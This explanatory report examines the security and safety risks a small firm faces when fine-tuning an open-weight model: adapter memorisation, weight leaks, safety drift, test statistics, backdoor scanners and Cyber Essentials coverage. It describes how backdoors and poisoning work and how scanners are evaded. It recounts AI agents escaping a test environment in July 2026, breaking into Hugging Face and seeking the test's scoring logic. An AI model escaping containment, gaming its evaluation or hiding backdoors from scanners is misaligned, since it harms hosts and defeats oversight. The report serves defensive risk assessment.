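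The number of passes over the data matters too. In *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026), LoRA training with 20 passes produced substantial memorisation. Joining several training examples into one long sequence reduced memorisation so sharply that the researchers could no longer test their defence properly. This was a side observation, but it suggests that routine training settings can greatly affect privacy.

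### Could an adapter hold the whole support log?

An adapter is small, which limits how much it can give away. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured the limit by training adapters on random sequences, which a model can predict only by storing them. They counted the memorised bits of a sequence x as

m(x) = max(0, −log₂ Q(x) − ℓ(x))

where Q(x) is the probability of x under the random process that produced it, and ℓ(x) is the number of bits it takes to encode x with the trained model's help. LoRA adapters stored between 2 and 3.4 bits per trained number, somewhat less than full fine-tuning of the same model.

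At that rate, the 44 million numbers in Pennywort's adapter could hold 11 to 19 megabytes. If the firm's 20,000 conversations average 200 words each, they come to about 24 megabytes of plain text, which ordinary compression would shrink to well under half. So in principle, the adapter has room for most or all of the support log.

In practice the adapter will hold far less than it could. Tan and colleagues trained some of their adapters for 256,000 steps solely to fill them. Three passes over 20,000 conversations, in batches of 64, take fewer than 1,000 steps. Much of what the adapter learns in those steps will be general habits such as tone.

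Short secrets are still at risk. When the researchers planted secret numbers in the answers of an ordinary training task, the adapter stored 92% of the information in two-digit numbers and 60% of the information in eight-digit ones. An eight-digit number has 100 million possible values, and knowing 60% of the information in it narrows these to the equivalent of about 1,600. The 60% is an average, so some numbers may be fully recoverable and others hardly at all. The same adapter stored none of the secrets when the researchers trained it by rewarding good answers, because it almost never produced a secret by chance and so was not rewarded for one.

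Pennywort's developer removed names and card numbers from the log, but she may not have thought of the code for a guesthouse's key safe. If staff sent the same code to 50 guests, it appears in 50 replies. Software that deletes duplicate rows would miss it because the rest of each reply is different. Phone numbers that guests typed are probably safer, since the model learns to write only the support desk's replies.

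An attacker can extract memorised training details without leaked weights. In the experiments by Noor and colleagues, the attacker needed only to send messages to the model. A leak makes extraction easier because the attacker no longer faces usage limits or logging. The developer also can't rely on the usual statistical tests to rule out extraction, because Noor and colleagues found that strong signs of memorisation in those tests did not reliably identify which details the model would output.

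The original support log is much more valuable to a thief than the adapter, because it contains every word, including whatever the developer removed before training. The log may well be on the same server as the adapter.

### How weights get out

Anyone who has an access token can use it, usually without the second login step that a person logging in would face. People often leave tokens in program code, shared documents or data that they later publish. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, an AI agent found 14 users' credentials in a single public dataset on the site, and the accounts these credentials opened had permission to upload as well as download. Upload permission can make a leaked token more dangerous than a leaked model, because whoever holds the token could replace Pennywort's adapter with an altered one, and the server would fetch it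 as usual.

Weights also leak when someone makes the storage that holds them public by mistake. One wrong setting may be enough to expose a repository or cloud folder, and a forgotten backup can remain exposed long after the developer has secured the original.

Servers without a login are another weak point. In the July break-in, the agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running without a password, and used it as a base for further attacks. Modal told OpenAI that its own platform was not compromised. The application was a cybersecurity test, not a chatbot, but a developer trying out a model can just as easily leave its server open. Strangers can then use the model for free, and a flaw in the server software may let them reach the model's files too.

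Staff and customers can take copies of the weights. In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a strong model of unknown origin to Hugging Face under the name Miqu. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, soon confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model. Mistral had made that model by retraining Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published. Mistral had watermarked the copy, which can help trace a leak but can't recover the file. Hobbyists soon began building new models from the leaked copy.

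The Miqu leak is old by the field's standards, but its cause is ordinary. Pennywort would run the same risk if it gave a hotel chain a copy of its model to run in-house. It runs a similar risk when its developer leaves with the adapter on her laptop and a token that still works.

There appears to be no reliable count of leaks from small firms. Many firms wouldn't notice one, and those that did would have little reason to announce it.

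### What the break-in at Hugging Face reached

A firm can handle its own files carefully and still lose them if somebody breaks into the company that stores them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and entered Hugging Face's internal systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents took part. They mainly sought information about how the test's automatic scoring worked, and did not particularly target customers' models.

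The agents did get credentials. In its *Security incident disclosure* of 16 July 2026, Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials that its services used. It found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or apps, and advised all users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

The agents also got some private customer data. According to Hugging Face's fuller timeline of 27 July, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to contain material related to the hacking tests. The company added that the break-in affected no other customer-facing models or datasets. The only customer records the agents read were technical data about searches.

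OpenAI reports that its agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained the equivalent of administrator access to one group of servers, and downloaded four of the company's private code repositories. METR also describes access to private repositories and database records.

None of these accounts reports that the agents took a customer's private model, which is reassuring but not conclusive. METR had agreed with OpenAI not to assess how far the compromise extended, so its report can't confirm the two companies' accounts on this point. Hugging Face based its timeline on the roughly 17,600 actions it could recover. The agents' motive is probably the best reason to believe that private models stayed safe, but other intruders may have different motives.

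The intruders were unusual, but they exploited common weaknesses. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's own list, which includes overly broad access and credentials that stayed valid for too long. A small firm is likely to have both. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that during the same incident its agents had used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts at four other services, so Hugging Face's users weren't the only people who had left credentials exposed.

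Pennywort would probably not make the adapter safer by keeping it only on its own server. That would avoid depending on a hub, but Pennywort has one busy developer, while Hugging Face has a security team that noticed the intrusion within days.

### Do these leaks endanger the public?

A leak is permanent, and the leaked model may have lost some of its refusals through safety drift. Leaks from careless firms could therefore add to the supply of AI models that will help with crimes, but that supply is already large. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags showed that their safeguards had been removed.

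That count relies on tags chosen by uploaders, and it probably includes many versions of the same few models. Even so, criminals have many models to choose from. Hugging Face's rules forbid models designed for breaking into systems or writing malicious code, but they may allow models that simply never refuse requests. In early October the site removed a model that its maker had advertised for cyberattacks, but several others with similar descriptions were still there in November.

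Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering everyone models without safeguards still creates a risk. This is a good argument for stricter rules on hubs, but it gives little reason to worry about Pennywort's adapter, because criminals who can't remove safeguards themselves can already download a better model without them.

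The danger of a leak also depends on how capable the base model is. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and that it complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests once its safeguards were gone. An 8-billion-parameter model is far less capable, and training it on conversations about late check-ins won't teach it to attack browsers. To judge the added danger of a leak, one should compare the tuned model with the most capable model that criminals can already download, not with its own base.

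By that standard, a few small firms are exceptions. A contract laboratory might train a model on unpublished work with dangerous pathogens, or a security consultancy might train one on reports of flaws its clients haven't yet fixed. The adapter could contain harmful knowledge that no public model has. The consultancy's secrets lose most of their value to attackers once the clients fix the flaws, but the laboratory's could stay dangerous for decades. Firms that tune models to detect fraud or abuse are a milder exception, because criminals could practise evading detection on a leaked copy.

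The harm from a leak is harder to judge when the tuning data was already public. A well-chosen collection of published papers contains no secrets, but a model trained on it might save a competent person months of reading. Whether that matters depends on how well the strongest open models already answer the same questions, and a small firm is poorly placed to find out.

### RAND's security levels

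The best-known standard for protecting weights was not written with small firms in mind. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should be able to stop:

| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders who steal deliberately |
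| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

RAND wrote its security levels for frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most advanced models. Their unreleased weights are very expensive to produce and exist nowhere else, so a thief would gain an ability that money alone might not buy. A state would have good reason to spend heavily on stealing them. RAND judged in 2024 that no laboratory could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would take years and government help.

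A state that wants Pennywort's base model can download it for free. The firm mostly has to worry about the attackers in levels 1 and 2 and its own staff's mistakes. Most of what RAND recommends for the higher levels would cost more than the adapter is worth. The laboratory with the pathogen data might need level 3 or above even if it has only 12 employees, because its size wouldn't matter to the people who would want its model.

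## Can testing show that a tuned model is safe to release?

Testing can show how a tuned model handles the kinds of request in the test, and whether training has weakened its refusals. It can't rule out a backdoor whose trigger the testers don't know. Scanners find many simple backdoors, but researchers have tried them on few models, and they miss some kinds of backdoor entirely.

### Refusals that fade without an attacker

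Safety drift is probably the most common problem in fine-tuned models. Before developers release a chat model, they train it to refuse harmful requests. Pennywort's 20,000 conversations contain almost no such requests, so the firm's own training never rewards the model for refusing, and the refusals can weaken as the model learns other things.

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safety even when the training data was entirely harmless. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations proposed since then. One is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. Another is that it depends on a small share of the weights, so a modest change can disturb it. The choice of examples matters too. In a 2024 experiment described in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), researchers picked out harmless examples that the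 model processed in a similar way to harmful ones, and training on them weakened the model's safety.

A firm can't tell from reading its training data whether a tuned model will still refuse harmful requests, because harmless examples can leave refusals intact or sharply reduce them. When Li and colleagues trained adapters on 5,000 ordinary examples, a small Llama model's refusals rose from 82% to 95%, and a small Qwen model's barely changed, from 100% to 99%. In the same survey, a deliberate attack using ten harmless examples cut refusals from 74% to 6% on the Llama model and from 100% to 22% on the Qwen model.

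### What public fine-tunes lost

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared 20 public variants of four open-weight models with the official chat versions. They used 15 standard tests to measure resistance to harmful requests and to requests for help with hacking, willingness to answer harmless requests, and general ability. All scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The table shows the results for harmful requests. A negative loss means the variant scored higher than the official version.

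| Official model | Its safety score | Points lost by each variant | Average loss | Average gain from the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.8 | 17.5, 14.2, 5.7, 3.1, 2.0, 1.9, 1.1, −6.2 | 4.9 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.0 | 13.5, 2.7, −0.5, −18.5 | −0.7 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.6 | 13.3, −3.3, −3.8, −11.9 | −1.4 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 55.0 | 6.4, 4.1, 0.3, −1.6 | 2.3 | 5.6 |

The averages are a poor guide to what an ordinary firm should expect. The variant that lost 17.5 points is an earlier form of Llama that never had the official version's chat and safety training. Excluding that variant lowers the family's average loss to 3.1 points. The makers of six other variants had deliberately removed refusals or trained on harmful data. Han and Takahashi also chose models that were well documented and varied, rather than a random sample.

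The closest match to Pennywort's assistant is LeetCoder, an adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on programming exercises. It lost 13.3 points on harmful requests and 14.9 on hacking requests. Its compliance with harmless requests also rose 9.2 points, so it seems to have become more compliant in general. Its description on the hub didn't mention safety, but Han and Takahashi found that safety notes were a poor guide to the results anyway.

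Even LeetCoder's loss is a rough figure. Three AI models judged the answers, and all three agreed on 22% of them. The majority counted some LeetCoder answers as harmful even though they began with a refusal. An 8-billion-parameter model whose maker had removed its refusals scored 3.8 points higher on safety than the official version, which suggests that differences of a few points mean little.

The proposed repair needs no further training. It finds a pattern in the official model's internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, then uses a small adapter to strengthen the response to that pattern. On the smallest Llama models, it more than made up for the average safety loss, but across all four measures it recovered only about 55% of what those models had lost. The figure was 36% for the small Qwen models and 10% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama models. The 27-billion-parameter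 models became slightly worse overall because they refused more harmless requests. LeetCoder's overall score rose by 0.1 points. A firm that applies such a repair still has to test the result.

### A before-and-after test

A tuned model's score means little without the original's score. In one experiment, Li and colleagues started with a Llama model that refused no more than 2% of harmful requests. After they added a backdoor, it complied with about 95% of the same requests, so that figure alone would overstate the attack's effect.

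Pennywort's developer should therefore test the base model and the tuned one with the same set of harmful requests, ordinary requests and questions about the task. The harmful requests should include some from published tests and some that suit her product, such as a request for another guest's door code. If the tuned model answers more of these than the base did, its refusals have weakened. The ordinary requests should include some that merely sound dangerous, such as how to light the gas stove or kill bedbugs, because training can also make a model refuse too much. In Han and Takahashi's study, the rate at which variants of the small Qwen model answered harmless requests fell by 20 points. The task questions show whether the model improved enough to justify the fine-tuning.

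The firm should test both models with the system prompt and settings it will use with guests. Han and Takahashi gave every model a prompt that told it to refuse unsafe requests, so their scores might not hold for an assistant without that instruction.

Someone also has to judge the answers. Li and colleagues mostly counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". This is quick, but it counts an answer as a refusal even if the model apologises and then helps. If the test has only a few hundred questions, the developer can read the answers herself, ideally without knowing which model wrote each one.

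Because both models answer the same questions, she can concentrate on the ones where they differ. Suppose she asks 200 harmful questions, and the models differ on 20. On 16 of these the base refused and the tuned model complied, and on 4 it was the other way round. Refusals have fallen by (16 − 4)/200, or 6 percentage points. If tuning had made no difference, each of the 20 would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a split at least this uneven would be

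2 × [C(20,16) + C(20,17) + C(20,18) + C(20,19) + C(20,20)] / 2^20 ≈ 0.012

where C(20,k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 20. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. With only 50 questions and the same proportions, the models would differ on five, split 4 to 1. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven 38% of the time, so the smaller test would probably leave her unsure about a real 6-point drop.

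### What 300 clean results prove

Now suppose the tuned model handles 300 harmful requests without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a tuned model passes all 300 tests, the developer can be fairly confident that it fails on fewer than about 1% of requests like those tested. With no failures, this upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. It is 5.8% for 50 tests and 3.0% for 100, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000. A single failure in 300 tests raises the bound to about 1.6%.

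A 1% failure rate can still matter. If guests make 2,000 such requests a year, 20 could go wrong. The calculation also assumes that the 300 tests are independent, which they aren't if they are rewordings of 30 requests. It applies only to inputs of the kind tested, so a test of single messages in English is weak evidence of how the model handles long conversations or messages in German. People who want to misuse the assistant will keep trying until they find a request that works, rather than picking requests at random. Han and Takahashi used fixed lists of questions and left out attacks that search for a model's weak points.

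Ordinary test messages are unlikely to reveal a backdoor whose trigger the tester doesn't know. Suppose the trigger works every time but appears in only one in a million ordinary messages. An attacker who knows the trigger can activate the backdoor with a single message, but the chance that 300 ordinary test messages include the trigger is about 0.03%. The backdoored model would almost certainly pass, as a clean one would, so passing is hardly any evidence that the model is clean.

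### Scanners for backdoored checkpoints

Several research groups have built scanners that look for a trigger even when the user doesn't know what it is. The scanners need the model's files, which firms have for open-weight models but not for closed ones. Unlike most detectors for shared adapters, they can examine a complete checkpoint.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the best tested of these scanners. The scanner runs the suspect model and uses three patterns that Microsoft found in backdoored models. These models tend to reproduce fragments of the poisoned training examples, sometimes including the trigger. The trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the message and makes its answer unusually predictable. An incomplete trigger often still works. The scanner collects memorised fragments, scores them and ranks the likely triggers.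 It needs no extra training, and Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, including some tuned with LoRA.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, avoids running the suspect model. His scanner needs the suspect's weights, the base model and about five clean fine-tunes of the same base. For each word piece t in the vocabulary, it measures how strongly the changes to the weights act on that piece, then calculates

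z_t = (s_t − μ_t) / σ_t

where s_t is the measurement for the suspect, and μ_t and σ_t are the average and standard deviation for the clean fine-tunes. The piece with the highest z_t is the scanner's best guess at part of the trigger. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports early results from a third scanner.

| Scanner | Backdoored models caught | Clean models wrongly flagged |
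|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 36 of 41 with a fixed response to the trigger | 0 of 13 |
| Khilar | 14 of 14, all with fewer than 1 billion parameters | 0 of 6 |
| *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, first trial | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 marked "suspicious" |

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports the rates for Microsoft's scanner. As with the adapter detectors, the tests included few clean models, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% for Microsoft's scanner and 39% for Khilar's. In its first trial, the third scanner caught every backdoored model but cleared none of the clean ones, so its warnings gave the user very little information.

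If one downloaded model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 88% of backdoored models and flags 5% of clean ones, only about one alarm in 58 is real. But Pennywort's developer could check an alarm from Microsoft's scanner by adding the suggested triggers to ordinary messages and seeing whether the model misbehaves.

### Backdoors the scanners miss

Microsoft acknowledges that its scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It works less well when the response varies, as with a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code. In a test on six models with this kind of backdoor, it reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all. A backdoor that makes an assistant approve improper refunds might be similarly hard to find if the assistant words each approval differently.

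Poisoning without a trigger is even harder to detect with a scanner that searches for one. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) ran a publicly released scanner, apparently Microsoft's, on 30 models. The scanner flagged none of the 18 that had been poisoned to behave badly on a whole type of task. The text it extracted from all 18 contained fragments of the biased content, so a person reading that text might have noticed something the scanner missed. The scanner also failed to extract the trigger from two models whose backdoors worked every time.

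*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the assumption that backdoored models reveal their training data. The model's backdoor was triggered by a topic rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of the 512 texts it produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor. This suggests that backdoors triggered by a topic will be difficult to find, although the paper did not test Microsoft's full scanner, which extracts memorised text in a more targeted way.

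Khilar's scanner has not been shown to work on models much larger than a billion parameters, and Pennywort's model has eight billion. Khilar also tested whether an attacker could evade the scanner. When he took its method into account while training a backdoor, the scanner no longer found the backdoor, which worked as well as before. Mathematicians have proved that an attacker can hide backdoors in certain kinds of network so that no practical inspection of the weights will reveal them. Those proofs assume that the attacker builds the weights directly, so they may not apply to backdoors that come from poisoned training data.

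### Why results from one model may not apply to another

The experiments in Li and colleagues' May 2026 survey are a good reason for a firm to test its own model instead of relying on published research. They repeated published attacks and defences on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion to 4 billion parameters, using two consumer GPUs.

The attacks' success varied widely. With the smaller of two doses of poisoned data, a backdoor for AI agents worked 90% of the time on the smallest Llama model, 70% on a larger Llama chat model, 15% on a Qwen chat model and never on the version of that Qwen model without chat training. With the larger dose, it worked every time on all five models, but on four of them it also activated on at least 70% of ordinary requests, so a user would soon have noticed.

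Some attacks that looked alarming in the original papers largely failed. Editing the weights directly had succeeded almost every time on GPT-2, a model from 2019, but it never succeeded more than 40% of the time on the newer models, and its success rate was at or near zero in half of the tests. Another attack had spread a backdoor from one language to others more than 90% of the time on larger models, but it failed to do so in all 24 tests on these small ones. But newer models aren't safe in general, because an attack on the part of a model that represents individual words succeeded every time.

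Defences generalised even less well, especially when Li and colleagues tested them against attacks from a different stage of fine-tuning. With any of three methods that strengthen a model before fine-tuning, that word-level attack still succeeded at least 98% of the time. A detector that had been almost perfect in its developers' tests caught at most 2% of triggered messages at a 5% false-alarm rate. It looks for changes in a model's refusals, which the word-level backdoor did not change.

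Trying to repair a backdoored model can make it less safe. One method deletes weights that seem to contribute to harmful answers. It cut a backdoor's success rate from 84% to 44% on a Llama chat model, but raised it from 64% to 98% on a Llama model without chat training. The second model also went from complying with 4% of harmful requests without the trigger to complying with 88%. A developer who tries a repair should therefore repeat the whole before-and-after test.

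These experiments also have limits, because all the models were smaller than Pennywort's and many of the safety tests used only 50 to 100 requests. Li and colleagues treat a rise from 82% to 88% after one repair as evidence that it backfired, but with 50 requests that is a difference of three answers. The largest changes are much more convincing evidence.

### What a passed test justifies

If Pennywort's model passes, the developer has good grounds to release that version, with the tools it had during the test, to guests who ask the kinds of question she tested. A clean scan adds a little reassurance about simple backdoors. Neither result shows that the base model's supplier is trustworthy or justifies skipping checks on the training data.

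Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if the firm keeps training new versions until one passes. A model that fails on 1% of requests has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 tests without a failure. If the firm trains five such versions and tests each on a different set of 300 questions, the chance that at least one passes is about 22%. Reusing the same questions is worse, because the firm may choose a version that happens to do well on them. The firm should set the pass mark in advance and save some questions for the final version.

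Any later change to the weights, the system prompt or the software calls for another test, and some of the larger AI standards require one. A change in what the assistant is allowed to do also calls for another test. A failure rate of up to 1% may be tolerable when the worst outcome is a £20 refund, but the same test result wouldn't justify letting the model refund £500.

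## What do baseline certificates such as Cyber Essentials cover?

Cyber Essentials, the British government's baseline certificate, covers logins, software updates, firewalls and ordinary malware. It would protect Pennywort's accounts and computers fairly well, but it would have almost no effect on which model the developer downloads, what data she trains it on or whether she tests the result.

### How the scheme works

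A baseline certificate shows that an organisation meets a short list of basic security requirements. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, writes the requirements for Cyber Essentials. The company IASME runs the scheme through about 380 licensed certification bodies. Version 3.3 of the requirements, the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2026), has five controls.

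| Control | Main things a firm must do |
|---|---|
| Firewalls | Block connections from the internet unless someone has approved them |
| Secure configuration | Remove unneeded accounts and software, and change default passwords |
| Security updates | Install fixes for serious flaws within 14 days |
| User access control | Give each person a separate account with only the access the job needs |
| Malware protection | Run anti-malware software, or let only approved programs run |

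At the basic level, the firm fills in a questionnaire, a director or owner approves the answers, and an assessor marks them. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the firm's systems. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials Plus Test Specification v3.2* (April 2025) sets out five tests. The assessor scans the firm's systems from the internet, looks for missing updates on a sample of devices, and checks malware protection, login settings and the separation of administrator accounts. With few exceptions, a firm that fails one test fails the whole assessment.

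Firms must renew the certificate every year, according to an older question set published by the security company Bulletproof (2022). The certificate describes the firm's systems on the day of issue. Under rules announced in IASME's *Important Update* (2026), a director must promise that the firm will keep meeting the requirements until renewal.

The same announcement shows why outside testing is useful. IASME's audits found a few firms that had failed the Plus update test and then updated only the devices in the assessor's sample. Assessors now retest with a second random sample, and a firm that fails again loses its basic certificate too. Only 1.1% of applicants fail the basic assessment, according to the NCSC's brochure *Cyber Essentials*. Most firms may prepare well, but because the assessment is a questionnaire, a firm that misunderstands its own systems can also pass.

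Version 3.3 of Cyber Essentials applies to all assessments started since 27 April 2026. The five controls are unchanged, but the marking is stricter. A firm now fails automatically if it installs updates for serious vulnerabilities late or doesn't use a second login step on a cloud service that offers one.

### Are the training server and the hub account in scope?

The NCSC defines a cloud service as an on-demand service that runs on shared infrastructure, is accessed over the internet through an account, and stores or processes a firm's data. Firms can't leave cloud services out of the assessment. Pennywort's rented GPU server qualifies. The requirements don't mention model hubs, but a private repository that holds the firm's adapter fits the definition. IASME's *Cyber Essentials Self-Assessment Preparation Booklet* (2026), which contains the current questions, counts even social media accounts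 as cloud services.

A server that Pennywort owned might fall outside the assessment. IASME tells applicants to leave out development and testing networks and to separate them from everything else with a firewall or a VLAN (a virtual division of a network). A GPU machine in Pennywort's office could arguably belong to such a network, even though it would hold thousands of real customer conversations. The certificate would then be marked "Partial Organisation", and IASME would not publish the firm's description of what it had left out. The developer's laptop would stay in scope either way, because firms can't exclude devices that employees use.

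### Logins and access tokens

Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone app. Cyber Essentials requires it for every user of a cloud service that offers it, even at extra cost. This is probably the most useful rule for protecting Pennywort's tuned weights. A criminal who bought or guessed the developer's hub password could not log in with that password alone, and so could not download the adapter or make the repository public.

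Cyber Essentials also requires firms to close accounts when people leave, which addresses part of the risk from a departing developer. Staff must use administrator accounts only for administrative work. The NCSC explains that malware usually runs with the rights of whoever opened it. A malicious model file would therefore do less damage if the developer loaded it from an ordinary account, though it could still read any data and tokens available to that account.

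The requirements have no specific rule for access tokens. The NCSC uses "token" to mean something a person uses to log in, such as a USB security key. IASME's guidance on accepted login methods also deals with people signing in. *No MFA?*, by the certification company Cybertec Security, interprets the multi-factor rule as covering "all interactive logins", which would leave out a server that fetches an adapter with a token.

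An assessor could interpret some general rules as covering tokens, such as the duty to limit access and to change passwords after a suspected theft. But firms don't have to make tokens expire, restrict them to downloads or keep them out of program code. The NCSC advises against forcing regular password changes, which is sensible because people tend to choose weaker passwords if they have to keep replacing them. This is poor advice for tokens, though, since long-lived credentials contributed to the July break-in at Hugging Face.

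### Updates to AI software

The NCSC's definition of software includes libraries, scripts and interpreters (programs, such as Python, that run scripts), and IASME adds frameworks. Transformers and PyTorch therefore count as software, as does any Python code that comes with a model. The definition doesn't mention weights or datasets.

A firm must install an update within 14 days if the supplier calls the flaw critical or high-risk, the flaw scores at least 7 on the 10-point CVSS severity scale, or the supplier doesn't state how serious it is. On a strict reading, the last condition would have required firms to install the quiet fix to Transformers by 18 March 2026, 11 weeks before the flaw became public. The rule can't help before a fix exists, and a developer may not realise that an update contains one.

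All software must also be "supported", which the NCSC defines as having a supplier that has committed to regular security fixes and states when they will end. IASME accepts free and open-source software if the firm follows the licence, but many of the packages on Pennywort's server probably come from volunteers who have never given an end date. A strict assessor could therefore object to much of an ordinary AI training setup.

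In practice, the basic assessment is unlikely to check Python packages. IASME asks for the versions of a firm's browsers, email programs, office software and malware protection, but not for a list of packages. The developer would have to answer a general question about whether all her software is supported, and few people in her position could be sure. The Plus assessor's scan for missing updates covers rented servers, so it might find some outdated packages.

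### Malware protection on a Linux server

Firms can meet the malware requirement with anti-malware software or allow listing, which means letting only approved programs run. Anti-malware software is an option only for Windows and macOS, so firms must use allow listing on any other device. The NCSC also requires code signing, which adds a digital signature that identifies a program's maker and shows whether anyone has altered the program.

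The developer's laptop is easy to deal with, because IASME accepts the protection built into Windows and macOS. The Linux training server is much harder. AI developers constantly install packages and run scripts, most of which aren't signed applications. Even strict allow listing would leave a large gap, because Pennywort has to approve Python to train anything. A malicious pickle file runs its instructions inside Python, so allow listing wouldn't block them. It could still stop an attack that went on to start a separate program, such as a cryptocurrency miner.

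IASME appears to have published no guidance on Linux servers used for AI training, and its general guidance is looser than the NCSC's wording. An older IASME page tells firms to use approved apps on "all other devices", but its only examples are smartphones, tablets and Chromebooks. IASME's *Malware Protection*, a page of common questions, describes allow listing as keeping a list of approved applications that can access the firm's data. According to the booklet, firms can enforce this list through policy and staff training instead of technical controls.

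The booklet's main malware question covers desktops, laptops, tablets and phones but not servers, although the introduction to the malware section includes them. Applicants can answer "none of the above" and explain. Whether Pennywort's server passes probably depends on the explanation and the assessor.

A Cyber Essentials Plus assessor would examine the server more closely, because the NCSC includes rented cloud servers in the malware test. To test anti-malware software, the assessor typically tries to email harmless test files or download them through a browser. Neither method resembles the way a Python program fetches a model from a hub.

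### What the requirements leave out

Cyber Essentials has no requirements for where models or training data come from, or for testing a model's behaviour. A firm could train on a stranger's dataset, load a stranger's adapter and release the result untested without breaching any of the five controls. It doesn't need to keep a list of the models it uses, because the scheme only recommends tracking assets.

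The firewall rules cover connections coming in from the internet, so they help against the kind of mistake that exposed a Modal customer's application in July. But malicious model files usually make the victim's computer connect out to the attacker, as the fake Qwen2 file did in March. The only outbound rule is that anti-malware software must block malicious websites, and this doesn't apply to a Linux server that uses allow listing. The rules therefore don't require anything that would stop an attacker from sending a stolen adapter out of such a server.

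Cyber Essentials recommends backups but does not require them. Pennywort could retrain a lost adapter cheaply, but only if it still had the cleaned conversations. If an intruder replaced the live adapter, Pennywort would also need a copy it knew to be good.

Cyber Essentials does not cover custom parts of web applications, for which the NCSC refers firms to a separate government code on software security. An assessor would not examine Pennywort's chat window, the connection to its booking tools or the limit on refunds, because Pennywort wrote these itself. The login page for guesthouse owners must still meet the password rules, because IASME asks about services that give customers access to private data.

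The table shows how far the requirements cover the five threats and safety drift. "Partly covered" means the controls would stop some common forms of the problem.

| Threat | Verdict | What helps | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious model file | Partly covered | Prompt updates, ordinary user accounts, anti-malware software on laptops | No rule on which models to load; weak protection on Linux; no limit on most outbound connections |
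| Backdoored weights | Not covered | Nothing directly | No checks on the supplier or on the model's behaviour |
| Poisoned training data | Not covered | A second login step makes it harder to edit data through a stolen staff account | No rule on the source or content of data |
| Compromised adapter | Not covered | A second login step protects the firm's own repository from password thieves | No rule on borrowed adapters; a stolen token could still let someone replace the firm's own |
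| Leak of tuned weights | Partly covered | Second login step, closing leavers' accounts, blocking unapproved incoming connections | Access tokens, outbound copying, and questions that make the assistant reveal training data |
| Safety drift | Not covered | Nothing | No testing before or after fine-tuning |

### Singapore's version

Singapore has a certificate with almost the same name, aimed mainly at small and medium-sized firms, and its second edition includes AI requirements. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cyber Essentials mark* (2025) lets each applicant choose which areas to certify: general cybersecurity, cloud services, industrial systems, AI, or any combination. The AI requirements apply only if the firm chooses AI, so a firm that trains models every day could hold the certificate without meeting any of them.

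The two schemes also differ on more ordinary matters.

| | UK | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate lasts | One year | Two years |
| Serious updates | Within 14 days | As soon as feasible |
| Multi-factor login | All users of cloud services that offer it | Administrators of important systems |
| Backups | Recommended | Required, and stored separately |
| Approval of new software | Required only under allow listing | Required |
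| Security logs | Not required | Required |

For Pennywort, the stricter British rules on logins and updates are probably worth more than Singapore's logs, though the backups would be welcome.

A firm that includes AI in its Singapore certificate must list the AI tools it uses and the datasets that go into them. It must approve AI assets before use, and its list of accounts must include access through programming interfaces. This last requirement comes closer to covering tokens than anything in the British text. The firm must check whether anyone could have manipulated the data it feeds to AI, clean that data where relevant, and check the AI's output for manipulation and invented facts. Staff must report unexpected AI behaviour, and the firm's plan for security incidents must cover at least one incident involving AI.

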